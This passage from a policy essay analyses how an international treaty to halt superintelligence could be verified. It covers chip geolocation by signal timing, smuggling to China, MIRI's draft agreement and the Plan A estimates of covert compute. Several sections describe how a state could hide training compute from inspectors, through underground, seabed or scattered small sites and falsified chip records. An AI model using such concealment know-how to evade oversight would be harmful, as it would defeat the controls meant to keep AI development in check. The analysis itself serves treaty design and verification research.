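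Chips that reported their own location would let a small staff check many more sites. One method uses the speed of light. A trusted computer at a known place sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time for the round trip sets a limit on the chip's distance:

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

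If a chip responds to a computer in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 400 kilometres away. It could be in southern Malaysia but not in Beijing, which is about 4,500 kilometres away and would need at least 45 milliseconds. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its response, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the secret key. Smugglers could no longer evade detection by copying a serial number onto another server.

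A smuggler could disconnect the chip. Officials would then know, perhaps within a day, that it had stopped responding, but not whether it was in China, in storage or broken. If hundreds of one customer's chips stopped responding at the same time, that would justify a visit. In the Megaspeed case, such a signal might have revealed missing chips months earlier, but it would not have shown who was renting the chips that stayed in Malaysia.

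Tang reports that some senators want the Commerce Department to track AI chips. Nvidia has developed optional software for locating its chips but opposes mandatory controls built into the hardware, arguing that hackers could exploit them. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "backdoor" that would let outsiders track or disable it. China would be unlikely to accept chips with reporting functions under a treaty unless its own engineers could examine the design.

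### What the controls have achieved

The various estimates can be combined into a rough picture of the compute available to China around the end of 2025.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese production | About 1.2 million | 47% |
| Smuggled chips | About 660,000 | 26% |
| Chips rented abroad | About 670,000 | 26% |

The figure for rented chips comes from IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, which cites reports for the number and does not present it as certain. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, also estimates that remote access supplies a quarter of China's AI compute, according to ChinaTechNews. If so, smuggling and renting supplied about half the total. Epoch AI equates 660,000 H100-equivalents with 3% of the world's stock, which implies that China's 2.5 million were about 11%, a small share despite the large gaps in the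 controls.

Export controls have done less to hold back Chinese AI models. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that the best American systems were at least several months ahead. Using benchmark scores, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that by early December the best downloadable Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Anthropic attributes the small gap partly to rented and smuggled chips and partly to distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), which export controls on chips do not prevent.

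Nobody can observe what Chinese laboratories would have built with unrestricted access to chips, but executives at several of them have named a shortage of compute as a main constraint, so the gap would probably have been smaller or absent. Following is also easier than leading, because a follower knows what is possible and can copy methods that work. A Chinese laboratory working alone might therefore reach the next advance more than three months after an American one. Still, the three-month gap is a warning to treaty designers that a large difference in compute may provide little extra time.

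#### China's own chips

Critics, including Nvidia, argue that the controls push Chinese customers towards domestic suppliers and so help China build a chip industry that American rules cannot reach. China restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025 even though the American government was willing to allow its sale, which fits this argument.

China's AI chip industry is still small. CFR considered a scenario in which Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, made 800,000 in 2025 (twice the highest public estimate), two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's output would still fall from 5% to 2% of Nvidia's in total computing power, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster and Nvidia sells more of them. David Feith, a former US official, cites Institute for Progress figures that put Huawei's 2026 production at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips,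 against 6.89 million for the United States. CFR, Anthropic and Feith all favour strong controls, but even if their figures for Huawei were several times too low, the company would remain far behind.

Huawei's estimated production for 2026 is a small percentage of Nvidia's output, but it still comes to between 150,000 and 400,000 H100-equivalents, counting each B300 as roughly 2.5. The upper figure approaches the amount that smugglers moved in 2025, and it could support a dangerous project even if it could not support an industry as large as America's.

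The controls on manufacturing equipment appear to have held better than those on finished chips. They are easier to enforce, and they limit what China can make as well as what it can buy. But they work slowly, and China is spending heavily to replace the machines it cannot import. A treaty that depended on them alone would weaken as China's chipmaking improved.

### If China had agreed to the controls

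China has no reason to help enforce rules meant to keep it behind. In its essay, Anthropic openly seeks a lead of 12 to 24 months for the United States and its allies. A treaty that limited both countries would give China something in return for compliance, because American companies would face the same limits. The United States would also have to open its data centres to inspection, which the present controls do not require.

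Under a global law, Chinese law would also prohibit chip smuggling. Dealers could no longer advertise smuggled chips openly, and Chinese customs officers would have a duty to stop the shipments that American investigators now track through Malaysia. Inspectors could compare Nvidia's sales records with the chips in Chinese data centres, and count the chips Huawei produces. Even a partial count could narrow the current estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents.

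Signing the treaty would not guarantee any of this. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after helping to write the treaty banning such weapons. An intelligence service that had spent years building smuggling networks could keep some of them running. China might also enter the treaty with undeclared chips, which the Plan A estimates address. Inspectors would need the right to check Chinese customs records, factories and data centres themselves, because the officials responsible for reporting smuggled chips might work for the same government that had ordered the chips.

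## MIRI's draft agreement to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would restrain their own developers and then everyone else's. American export controls, by contrast, restrict Chinese developers without China's consent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025, contains the full text of fifteen articles with commentary, and describes many of the numbers in it as best guesses. No government has adopted the agreement.

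MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. The draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which might take decades. People could keep using existing AI.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft bans measurable steps towards it. It also presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits is trying to build superintelligence, so enforcers would not have to prove intent.

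### Limits on training

Anyone could train a model with less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP without asking permission. For runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, developers would have to report their plans, code and data in advance, and inspectors would approve and monitor the work. Larger runs would be illegal.

The agreement would set a stricter limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and released many of them for anyone to download. A treaty could not recall the released models, but it could stop people from improving them much.

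These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, also wants to prevent superintelligence, but in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) he proposed a ceiling a thousand times higher than MIRI's.

| Proposal or law | Threshold (FLOP) | Rule above the threshold |
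|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | 10<sup>22</sup> | Inspectors approve and monitor training |
| MIRI's agreement | 10<sup>24</sup> | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | Duties to notify, test and protect the model |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked in 2025) | 10<sup>26</sup> | Duty to report to the government |
| Aguirre's proposal | 10<sup>27</sup> | Ban |

Scher and colleagues set their limit low because nobody can predict how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because algorithms keep improving. Barnett, one of those colleagues, later collected estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year (*The Closing Window*, 2026). If a dangerous system took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today, it would fit under the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in about four years at the slowest of these rates, and in little more than one year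 at the fastest. The limits would therefore have to fall over time unless the agreement also stopped research into better algorithms.

### Two countries in charge

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree to every decision. A new inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, would keep the records, coordinate inspections and update the technical rules. Its director-general could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Each Council member could veto the inspectorate's decisions.

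Other countries might gain seats later, but the draft does not guarantee them any. The Council could amend the agreement without a vote by the other members. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because it can act quickly, and because no AI agreement would work without the two leading countries.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, has the same training limits as MIRI's draft agreement but a very different council. The council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and would make most decisions by majority vote. No member state would have to accept an amendment it had voted against.

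The plan depends on Taiwan's chip factories, but China claims the island as its territory and would object to Taiwan signing as a state. MIRI suggests that Taiwan instead declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors. Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections in this way, through an arrangement with the United States.

### Gathering and monitoring the chips

Members would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips and place it under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay in place, while smaller clusters would move to shared sites that their owners could use remotely. MIRI has since added a limit on memory, which makes it harder to train a large model across many small, unregistered clusters (MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training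 operations during an AI pause* (2026)).

The 16-chip limit follows from how long a training run takes:

training time = FLOP needed / (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip)

The table uses the paper's assumption that each H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. The 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP column extends the paper's calculation to a run 100 times the legal limit.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | When the authors expect registration |
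|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Within two years |

MIRI expects the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips to take up to two years, but Article V of the draft agreement allows only 120 days. Countries that searched honestly could still miss the deadline.

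Registration makes it harder to train a model secretly, but a government could still do it openly. If it expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 chips, it could finish a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 12 days. If the world instead dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could still use existing AI. They acknowledge that this makes breakout time short, and they rely on other governments' willingness to act fast.

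Members would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. This rule would prevent the kind of doubt Iraq created when it destroyed weapons in secret.

Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to a registered site. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories make the main processors for nearly all AI chips. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making them. The Council could also cap yearly production to keep countries from stockpiling chips before leaving the agreement.

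#### Training or running a model

At registered sites, inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). Chips exchange far more data during large-scale training than during inference, so limiting the connection speed between groups of chips would obstruct training but still allow inference. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the work an operator had declared and compare the results. These methods are at an early stage. If none of them gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

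The draft allows less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres. Governments would probably insist on this, but it could leave the same gap that British and American experts faced in Russia, where the military laboratories stayed closed to them.

The draft permits inference because its authors judged in August 2025 that existing models could not do much to advance AI research by themselves. That judgment is less secure now that AI does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. Barnett warns that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to monitor very small clusters. The model's files would also be easy to hide, because even the largest downloadable models take up only about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive.

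### The ban on research

Limits on chips would leave much AI research untouched. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied 36 innovations behind two well-documented models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. According to MIRI's reply to critics, about two-thirds of them used less computing speed than 16 H100s, and about two-thirds used less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Even a cap of eight H100s would have allowed half of them. The sample leaves out methods that companies keep secret, and developers often need larger tests before they trust a new idea. Still, the study suggests that the chip rules alone would block only about a third of such innovations.

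Article VIII would ban some AI research. The ban would cover methods that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or reduce the compute it needs, ways of training models across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach prohibited work. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

The draft offers several ways to check compliance:

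- American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked.
- Auditors from both countries would work inside high-risk organisations. If OpenAI promised to stop research and only sell products, for example, they would check that it did. American nuclear power plants already have two resident government inspectors each.
- The inspectorate would keep a list of approved AI techniques. Developers could use only these in training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and an unfamiliar technique in their code would be evidence of illegal research.

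The list would make it hard to test a new method at scale on registered chips, but a covert project with its own chips would never submit its code.

MIRI describes restricting research as the harder part of the problem. It acknowledges that it has neither a good working definition of restricted research nor a settled way to verify the ban. Scher called verification one of the plan's "big question marks".

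MIRI is more hopeful about the number of people involved. The leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps only hundreds are critical to progress. MIRI guesses, very roughly, that algorithms would improve at a third of their current rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped. In the earlier example, the dangerous system would then fit under the limit after about 13 years at the slow rate, or a little over three at the fast one. This gain would disappear if AI systems could do the missing researchers' work.

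The ban would also face legal challenges. The US Constitution protects free speech, including much scientific publication. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thought of it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional. Its best chance to decide came in 1979, when the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case before the Court could rule.

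### An accusation, step by step

Suppose one member suspects another of hiding a training run. Articles X and XI set out what happens next:

1. The accuser notifies the accused country, the director-general and the Council. The accused must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation.
2. If the answer does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Council for a challenge inspection. Every Council member has to agree.
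3. The accused country must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision. In the meantime, officials from another member may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
4. Inspectors acceptable to both sides examine the site and report to the Council.
5. If the Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

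Inspectors could arrive about six days after the accusation if the Council agreed at once, whereas the Iran deal allowed up to 24 days. But the draft sets no deadline for the Council to approve an inspection or judge the results, so a reluctant member could use up most of the available time.

#### Protective actions

Under Article XII, a member may act against any country or group if it has "credible evidence" that the target is building superintelligence or is about to. Except in an emergency, the member should first try measures such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, it may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy the facilities.

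The attacker must publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians where practical, and stop once the threat ends. It may not use the danger as an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate for a measured attack that follows these rules.

A government could attack on its own reading of the evidence, without the Council's approval. The Council would review the attack afterwards and could respond if it found the attack unnecessary or disproportionate. Skipping prior approval lets governments act quickly, but it also removes the main safeguard against a mistake like the one over Iraq's weapons in 2003.

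### Accusing a great power

If China accused the United States of running a secret project, the United States could block the inspection. It could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement, because the draft does not exclude an accused member from the Council's decisions. China could do the same if the United States accused it. The Security Council has this weakness too, and MIRI's Council would begin with only the two countries most likely to accuse each other.

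China could still use its own intelligence services and its inspectors' reports from registered American sites, and the inspectorate would have to share all its records. If this evidence convinced China that the threat was real, it could impose sanctions or attack under Article XII. It could then veto any finding that the attack had been unjustified. The promise not to retaliate would do little to restrain American leaders if they believed the accusation was false.

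Smaller countries would have much less protection. The United States could veto an inspection if Brazil accused it, but Brazil would have no vote if the United States and China both accused it.

The rules on the book's website would let a majority of the 15 Council members approve an inspection, so an accused great power could not block it alone. But the United States and China might refuse to join an agreement that let other countries outvote them. Excluding the accused from the vote would not work in a two-member council, because the accuser would become the only judge. A neutral panel with the power to order inspections would avoid both problems, if the two governments would accept one.

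#### Leaving the agreement

A country leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it would have to remove its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or disable them under supervision. This would close the loophole that North Korea used, but only if the departing country cooperated.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Chips could also be designed to stop working unless several countries regularly renewed their licences. Both measures would work even against a government that had stopped cooperating, but they would not be easy to negotiate.

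### Countries and criminals outside the agreement

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement, and could also ban imports of AI services from those countries. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computers for permitted work, and richer members would help poorer ones with the cost of monitoring. MIRI expects most countries with many advanced chips to join because they depend on trade with the United States, China or both. This is its response to critics who doubt that the agreement would hold without worldwide membership.

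The ban on assisting prohibited research would also apply abroad. A researcher who moved to a non-member country to continue such work could face arrest, and the coalition would pay for safer jobs to make such moves less tempting. The coalition could also take protective actions against non-members, although those countries would not have agreed to treat an attack as legitimate.

A reader asked MIRI how the agreement would stop a Latin American drug cartel, which could buy unwanted chips and hire researchers who had lost their jobs because of the ban. MIRI replied that chips would stay valuable on the legal market because people could still use them to run existing models. It expected governments to crack down on smuggling, and social pressure to discourage the few people with the necessary skills from joining a cartel.

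The reply is reasonable for the early years. A cartel could buy 1,000 H100s for about $30 million at the 2025 price, but would still need three years to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If algorithms became a hundred times more efficient, however, the same chips could do the equivalent work in 12 days. Whether the agreement could contain criminals over several decades therefore depends largely on the research ban, which is the least developed part of the agreement.

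### Objections and replies

#### Lost benefits

Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would sacrifice useful AI, hurt companies and financial markets, and give up the American lead in AI. Their main reply is that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, a risk no other industry would be allowed to take. Existing models would remain available, and the inspectorate could exempt larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

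The strength of this argument depends on how large the risk is and how much a halt would reduce it. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely, or that companies can solve the safety problems as they go, could reasonably conclude that decades of delay would give up too much. The exemptions would also preserve fewer of AI's benefits if the most valuable discoveries require general-purpose AI.

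#### Abuse of power

The agreement would give governments new powers to watch researchers, inspect private data and control computers. The version on the book's website would let inspectors monitor researchers' whereabouts. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a successful company could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and international oversight as safeguards.

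Even if MIRI is right about the alternative, its draft could have stronger safeguards. It gives two governments control over the limits, inspections and amendments without requiring the other members' consent. An independent court or a larger council could reduce the risk of abuse, though either might slow the response to a real violation.

#### Missing political will

MIRI does not expect governments to sign the agreement soon. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that policies often lack support until a crisis or a change in public opinion makes them possible. It proposes starting with smaller steps. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and each would begin tracking the chips within its borders. They would then set up secure channels and notify each other of large training runs, and later test ways of verifying limits before agreeing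 on a halt.

The incident channel that the two countries agreed on in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps, but they have not agreed to exchange information about training runs. In a separate proposal, eva b suggests that middle powers form a coalition without waiting for the two countries, and use trade restrictions to press others, including the superpowers, to join a verification scheme such as MIRI's.

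Barnett lists 15 developments that could make a halt harder or impossible if governments wait, and rates them by how easily governments could undo them. A lack of enforcement is reversible, but algorithmic progress and the release of dangerous models are almost impossible to reverse. By the time a crisis persuaded governments to act, the agreement might no longer be workable.

#### Cheating

Critics also expect a country such as China to sign the agreement but run a covert project. MIRI replies that supply records, satellite images, inspections and informants would make a large project hard to hide. It guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape detection. These hidden chips would wear out, and monitoring of new production would make them hard to replace.

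The top of that range would be a serious failure, because a government that could gather 500,000 hidden H100s in one place could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in under three days. Even with 10,000, the run would take only about four months. MIRI's plan would then depend on informants, intelligence services and the research ban to expose the project, or on hidden chips being too scattered to use together.

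MIRI argues that leaders who feared extinction would demand whatever access they needed and threaten to destroy facilities they could not check. It calls this "verification at gunpoint". These leaders would also have less reason to cheat, since they would expect a superintelligence to kill their own people too. Both arguments depend on the leaders of every powerful country sharing that fear and their successors keeping it. A leader who thought the danger was exaggerated could sign the agreement in order to slow a rival down, and would see a secret project as a chance to win.

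## Finding a hidden AI project: the Plan A estimates

MIRI could only guess how many chips a government might hide from inspectors. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has tried to model this for a deal it designed. It estimates that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute, and that a covert project with so few chips would need more than ten years to build superintelligence. That would probably give inspectors enough time to find it. But the covert project might need only a few years if it obtained better algorithms.

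### The proposed deal

In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario that it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without a deal, developers would have built it in 2030.

Unlike MIRI's draft, Plan A would let developers keep improving AI up to a limit that the two governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s, when AI matched the best human experts, they would pause development and use these systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

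Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the Plan A scenario's text, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that neither government would have to trust the other. They would jointly control the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. All the chips would then move to data centres that both sides could audit. Engineers would need one or two years to get the monitoring technology ready.

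### How many chips could China hide?

In its supplement on covert projects, the group assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China's diversion and US enforcement are competent. It estimates that China would then obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute. This is an 80% interval, which leaves a one-in-five chance that the true share lies outside it. The estimate covers what China could take without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation", though American officials might still have strong suspicions.

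Published summaries of Plan A give different figures, partly because they describe different things. The figures can be put on a common scale using the scenario's global total of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029.

| Share of world compute | H100-equivalents | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200,000 | Low end of the group's interval |
| 0.25% | 500,000 | The branch of the scenario in which China cheats |
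| 0.75% | 1.5 million | The group's median estimate |
| 1.4% | 2.8 million | High end of the interval |
| 1.5% | 3 million | Alexander's summary |

The median does not account for the chance that someone detects the project. Alexander writes that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave 1.5% hidden, slightly more than the high end of the interval. His figure is closer to a bad case than to a central estimate.

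MIRI's guess of 10,000 to 500,000 hidden chips is much lower in absolute terms, but MIRI made it when the world had far fewer chips. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. MIRI's range is 0.05% to 2.3% of that stock, which contains the whole Plan A interval. This agreement only weakly supports either estimate, because both rely heavily on judgement. Members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert projects, and the group says it is still very uncertain.

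Chip smuggling provides a rough real-world check on the scenario. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. If China's government collected these chips and did not declare them, it would have more compute than the scenario's covert project.

### Why a hidden project would be slow

About half of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research. A covert project with 500,000 would therefore have 200 times less compute than all the open projects combined:

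100 million / 0.5 million = 200

A covert project would not necessarily be 200 times slower, because some research depends more on good ideas than on chips, and the open laboratories duplicate much of one another's work. Comparing it with the leading laboratories is more useful, since one of them might have built superintelligence by itself. A reply from the Plan A team, in the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, says that a covert project would have about 30 times less compute than those laboratories had before the deal.

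The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes the final stage of AI progress about five times as fast. If the same rule works in reverse, a project with less compute would take

time = leading laboratory's time × gap<sup>0.7</sup>

where the gap is how many times less compute it has. In the scenario, the leading laboratories are about a year from superintelligence when the pause takes full effect.

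| Compute gap | Time to do one year of a leading laboratory's work |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 2 years |
| 10 times | 5 years |
| 30 times | 11 years |
| 200 times | 41 years |

With the 30-fold gap, the work would take 11 years, close to the group's own answer of more than a decade. The table also shows that the time depends heavily on the number of hidden chips. If China hid three times as many as expected, the gap would be tenfold and the work would take about five years.

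One critic of Plan A suggested that most AI chips fail after about five years of use, though there is little good evidence on this. If half of the hidden chips failed every five years and China could not replace them, a stock of 500,000 would shrink to 125,000 in a decade.

The group would like governments to start the deal at least a year before AI can fully automate programming. If they waited until AI was doing most of the research, a covert project would begin with much better tools and less work left to do.

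A large ratio of legal to hidden chips can be falsely reassuring, because the ratio rises when legal companies install more chips, even though the covert project does not slow down. Extra legal compute could help other countries defend themselves against whatever the project built, but it would help much less if the project built a superintelligence that its makers could not control.

### What inspectors could find

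The chance of finding a secret data centre depends heavily on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed the ways of finding one and concluded that sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts (MW) or more, are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. Below that size, detection quickly becomes much harder.

Cooling equipment is the main clue in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 2,000 square metres of floor space and usually has cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant. A tower beside a small building stands out because, in the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. Epoch AI also looks for backup generators and electrical substations when it maps AI data centres.

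| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | Few other buildings of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units on the roof or the ground | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A 12-metre shipping container |

Electricity records become less useful in the same way. An earlier study estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Even at 10 MW, a steady load could belong to a chemical plant or a cryptocurrency mine. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone, some as large as 500 MW.

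#### A small test with satellite images

The 10 MW figure is based on a single 2025 study, in which Joshua Clymer tested software that identifies data centres in satellite images. The software recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Four misses are too few to show where detection starts to fail. The limit could be 4 MW or 9 MW, and intelligence agencies with better images might detect sites smaller than either. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort.

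Searching a whole country is also harder than recognising data centres in a test. Software that rules out 99.9% of ordinary buildings would still wrongly flag about 1,000 in every million, and analysts would need other evidence to decide which flagged buildings to inspect.

The limit becomes less reassuring as chips get more efficient, because satellites pick up signs of power use and cooling, while the danger depends on how much computing a site can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites an estimate that computing per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10 MW site using chips four years newer than the H100 would have the computing capacity of about 65,000 H100s.

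#### Deliberate concealment

A government that wanted to hide a data centre could put it underground or inside a factory that already used a lot of power. It could also generate its own electricity, which would keep the site out of the grid's records. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, and note that some aircraft carriers have reactors of roughly that scale. Vibration sensors could help confirm a suspected underground site, but inspectors would have to place them nearby, and the operators could dampen the vibrations.

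Koopmanschap and Barten therefore conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They call the evidence on concealment very uncertain.

Investigators can also use sales records to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, and they treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is weaker than it looks, because investigators can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. A company acting for its government could also report chips as broken or sold and then hand them over.

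The seabed is a more unusual hiding place. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a state could train a large model on 100,000 H100-equivalents under water. Power and cooling would be manageable, and satellites would probably not detect the extra heat except in calm, shallow water. Repairs would be the main difficulty. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour, and technicians could not reach the chips without raising the capsules that held them.

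A state could install many spare parts and connections instead, but this would be expensive and cause long delays. It would also need one of perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world that can lay the necessary power cables, and other countries can track those ships. Teague and colleagues consider underground or disguised sites on land more likely.

#### Many small sites

A cheater could also spread 100,000 H100-equivalents across 100 sites of 1,000 each, and each site would look much like a supermarket from above. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) warns that inspections would struggle with this approach as developers get better at training models across distant sites. Even in the United States, where most operators have no reason to hide, many data centres below 100 MW are obscure and "could add up to significant levels of AI compute", according to Epoch AI,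 quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

However, every extra site is another chance to be caught. If inspectors had a 1% chance of finding each site in a given month, independently of the others, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of the hundred:

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.63

The people and records at that site might then lead them to other sites. A government would have to hide each small site extremely well for scattering to be safer than building one large site underground.

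### The chance of discovery over time

Even weak detection can succeed given enough time. If satellites, auditors and informants have a combined 5% chance of exposing a covert project each month, the chance that it is still secret after *n* months is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Monthly chance of discovery | Still secret after 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 79% | 55% | 30% |
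| 5% | 54% | 29% | 5% | 0.2% |

With a 5% chance of detection each month, a hidden project that needs ten years would almost certainly be found, but nearly a third of projects that need only two years would finish undetected. To catch 95% of projects within a year, inspectors would need a monthly chance of about 22%.

Governments also need time to respond. If they took seven months to agree on the evidence and shut down a two-year project, they would have to discover it by its 17th month. The chance of that is 58%, compared with 71% for discovery at any time in the two years. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A explains in detail how to make compute visible but has no real procedures for making decisions.

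In practice, the monthly chance of detection would change over time. A project is easiest to notice while its builders are diverting chips and constructing the site, so one that stayed hidden through its first year might be much harder to find in its fifth. Some projects might also be nearly impossible to find. If one in five were, about 20% would remain secret after ten years even if inspectors found all the others.

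Plan A predicts that detection will improve. In the scenario, by 2040 the two governments have reliable lie detectors and ways to check AI systems without revealing private data. They are very confident that no covert project exists. Neither technology is ready today. If lie detectors never became reliable, inspectors would have to depend more on the methods they have now.

### When fewer chips are enough

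Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places AI models and benchmarks on a single scale, which allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Its estimate from this scale, as reported in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), is that algorithms were improving about sixfold a year.

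At that rate, work that needs a million chips today would need only 10,000 after about 2.6 years:

log(1,000,000 / 10,000) / log(6) ≈ 2.6

The work would then fit into a site that Clymer's software could only just recognise. After another 1.3 years, the work would need about 1,000 chips, and the site would look like a supermarket.

Other estimates are lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites gains of twofold to sixfold a year. RAND, an American research organisation, reports that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is a 2.8-fold gain each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines four estimates into a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. It focuses mainly on the cost of running a model rather than training it.

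| Estimate | Gain per year | Time until 10,000 chips can do the work of a million |
|---|---|---|
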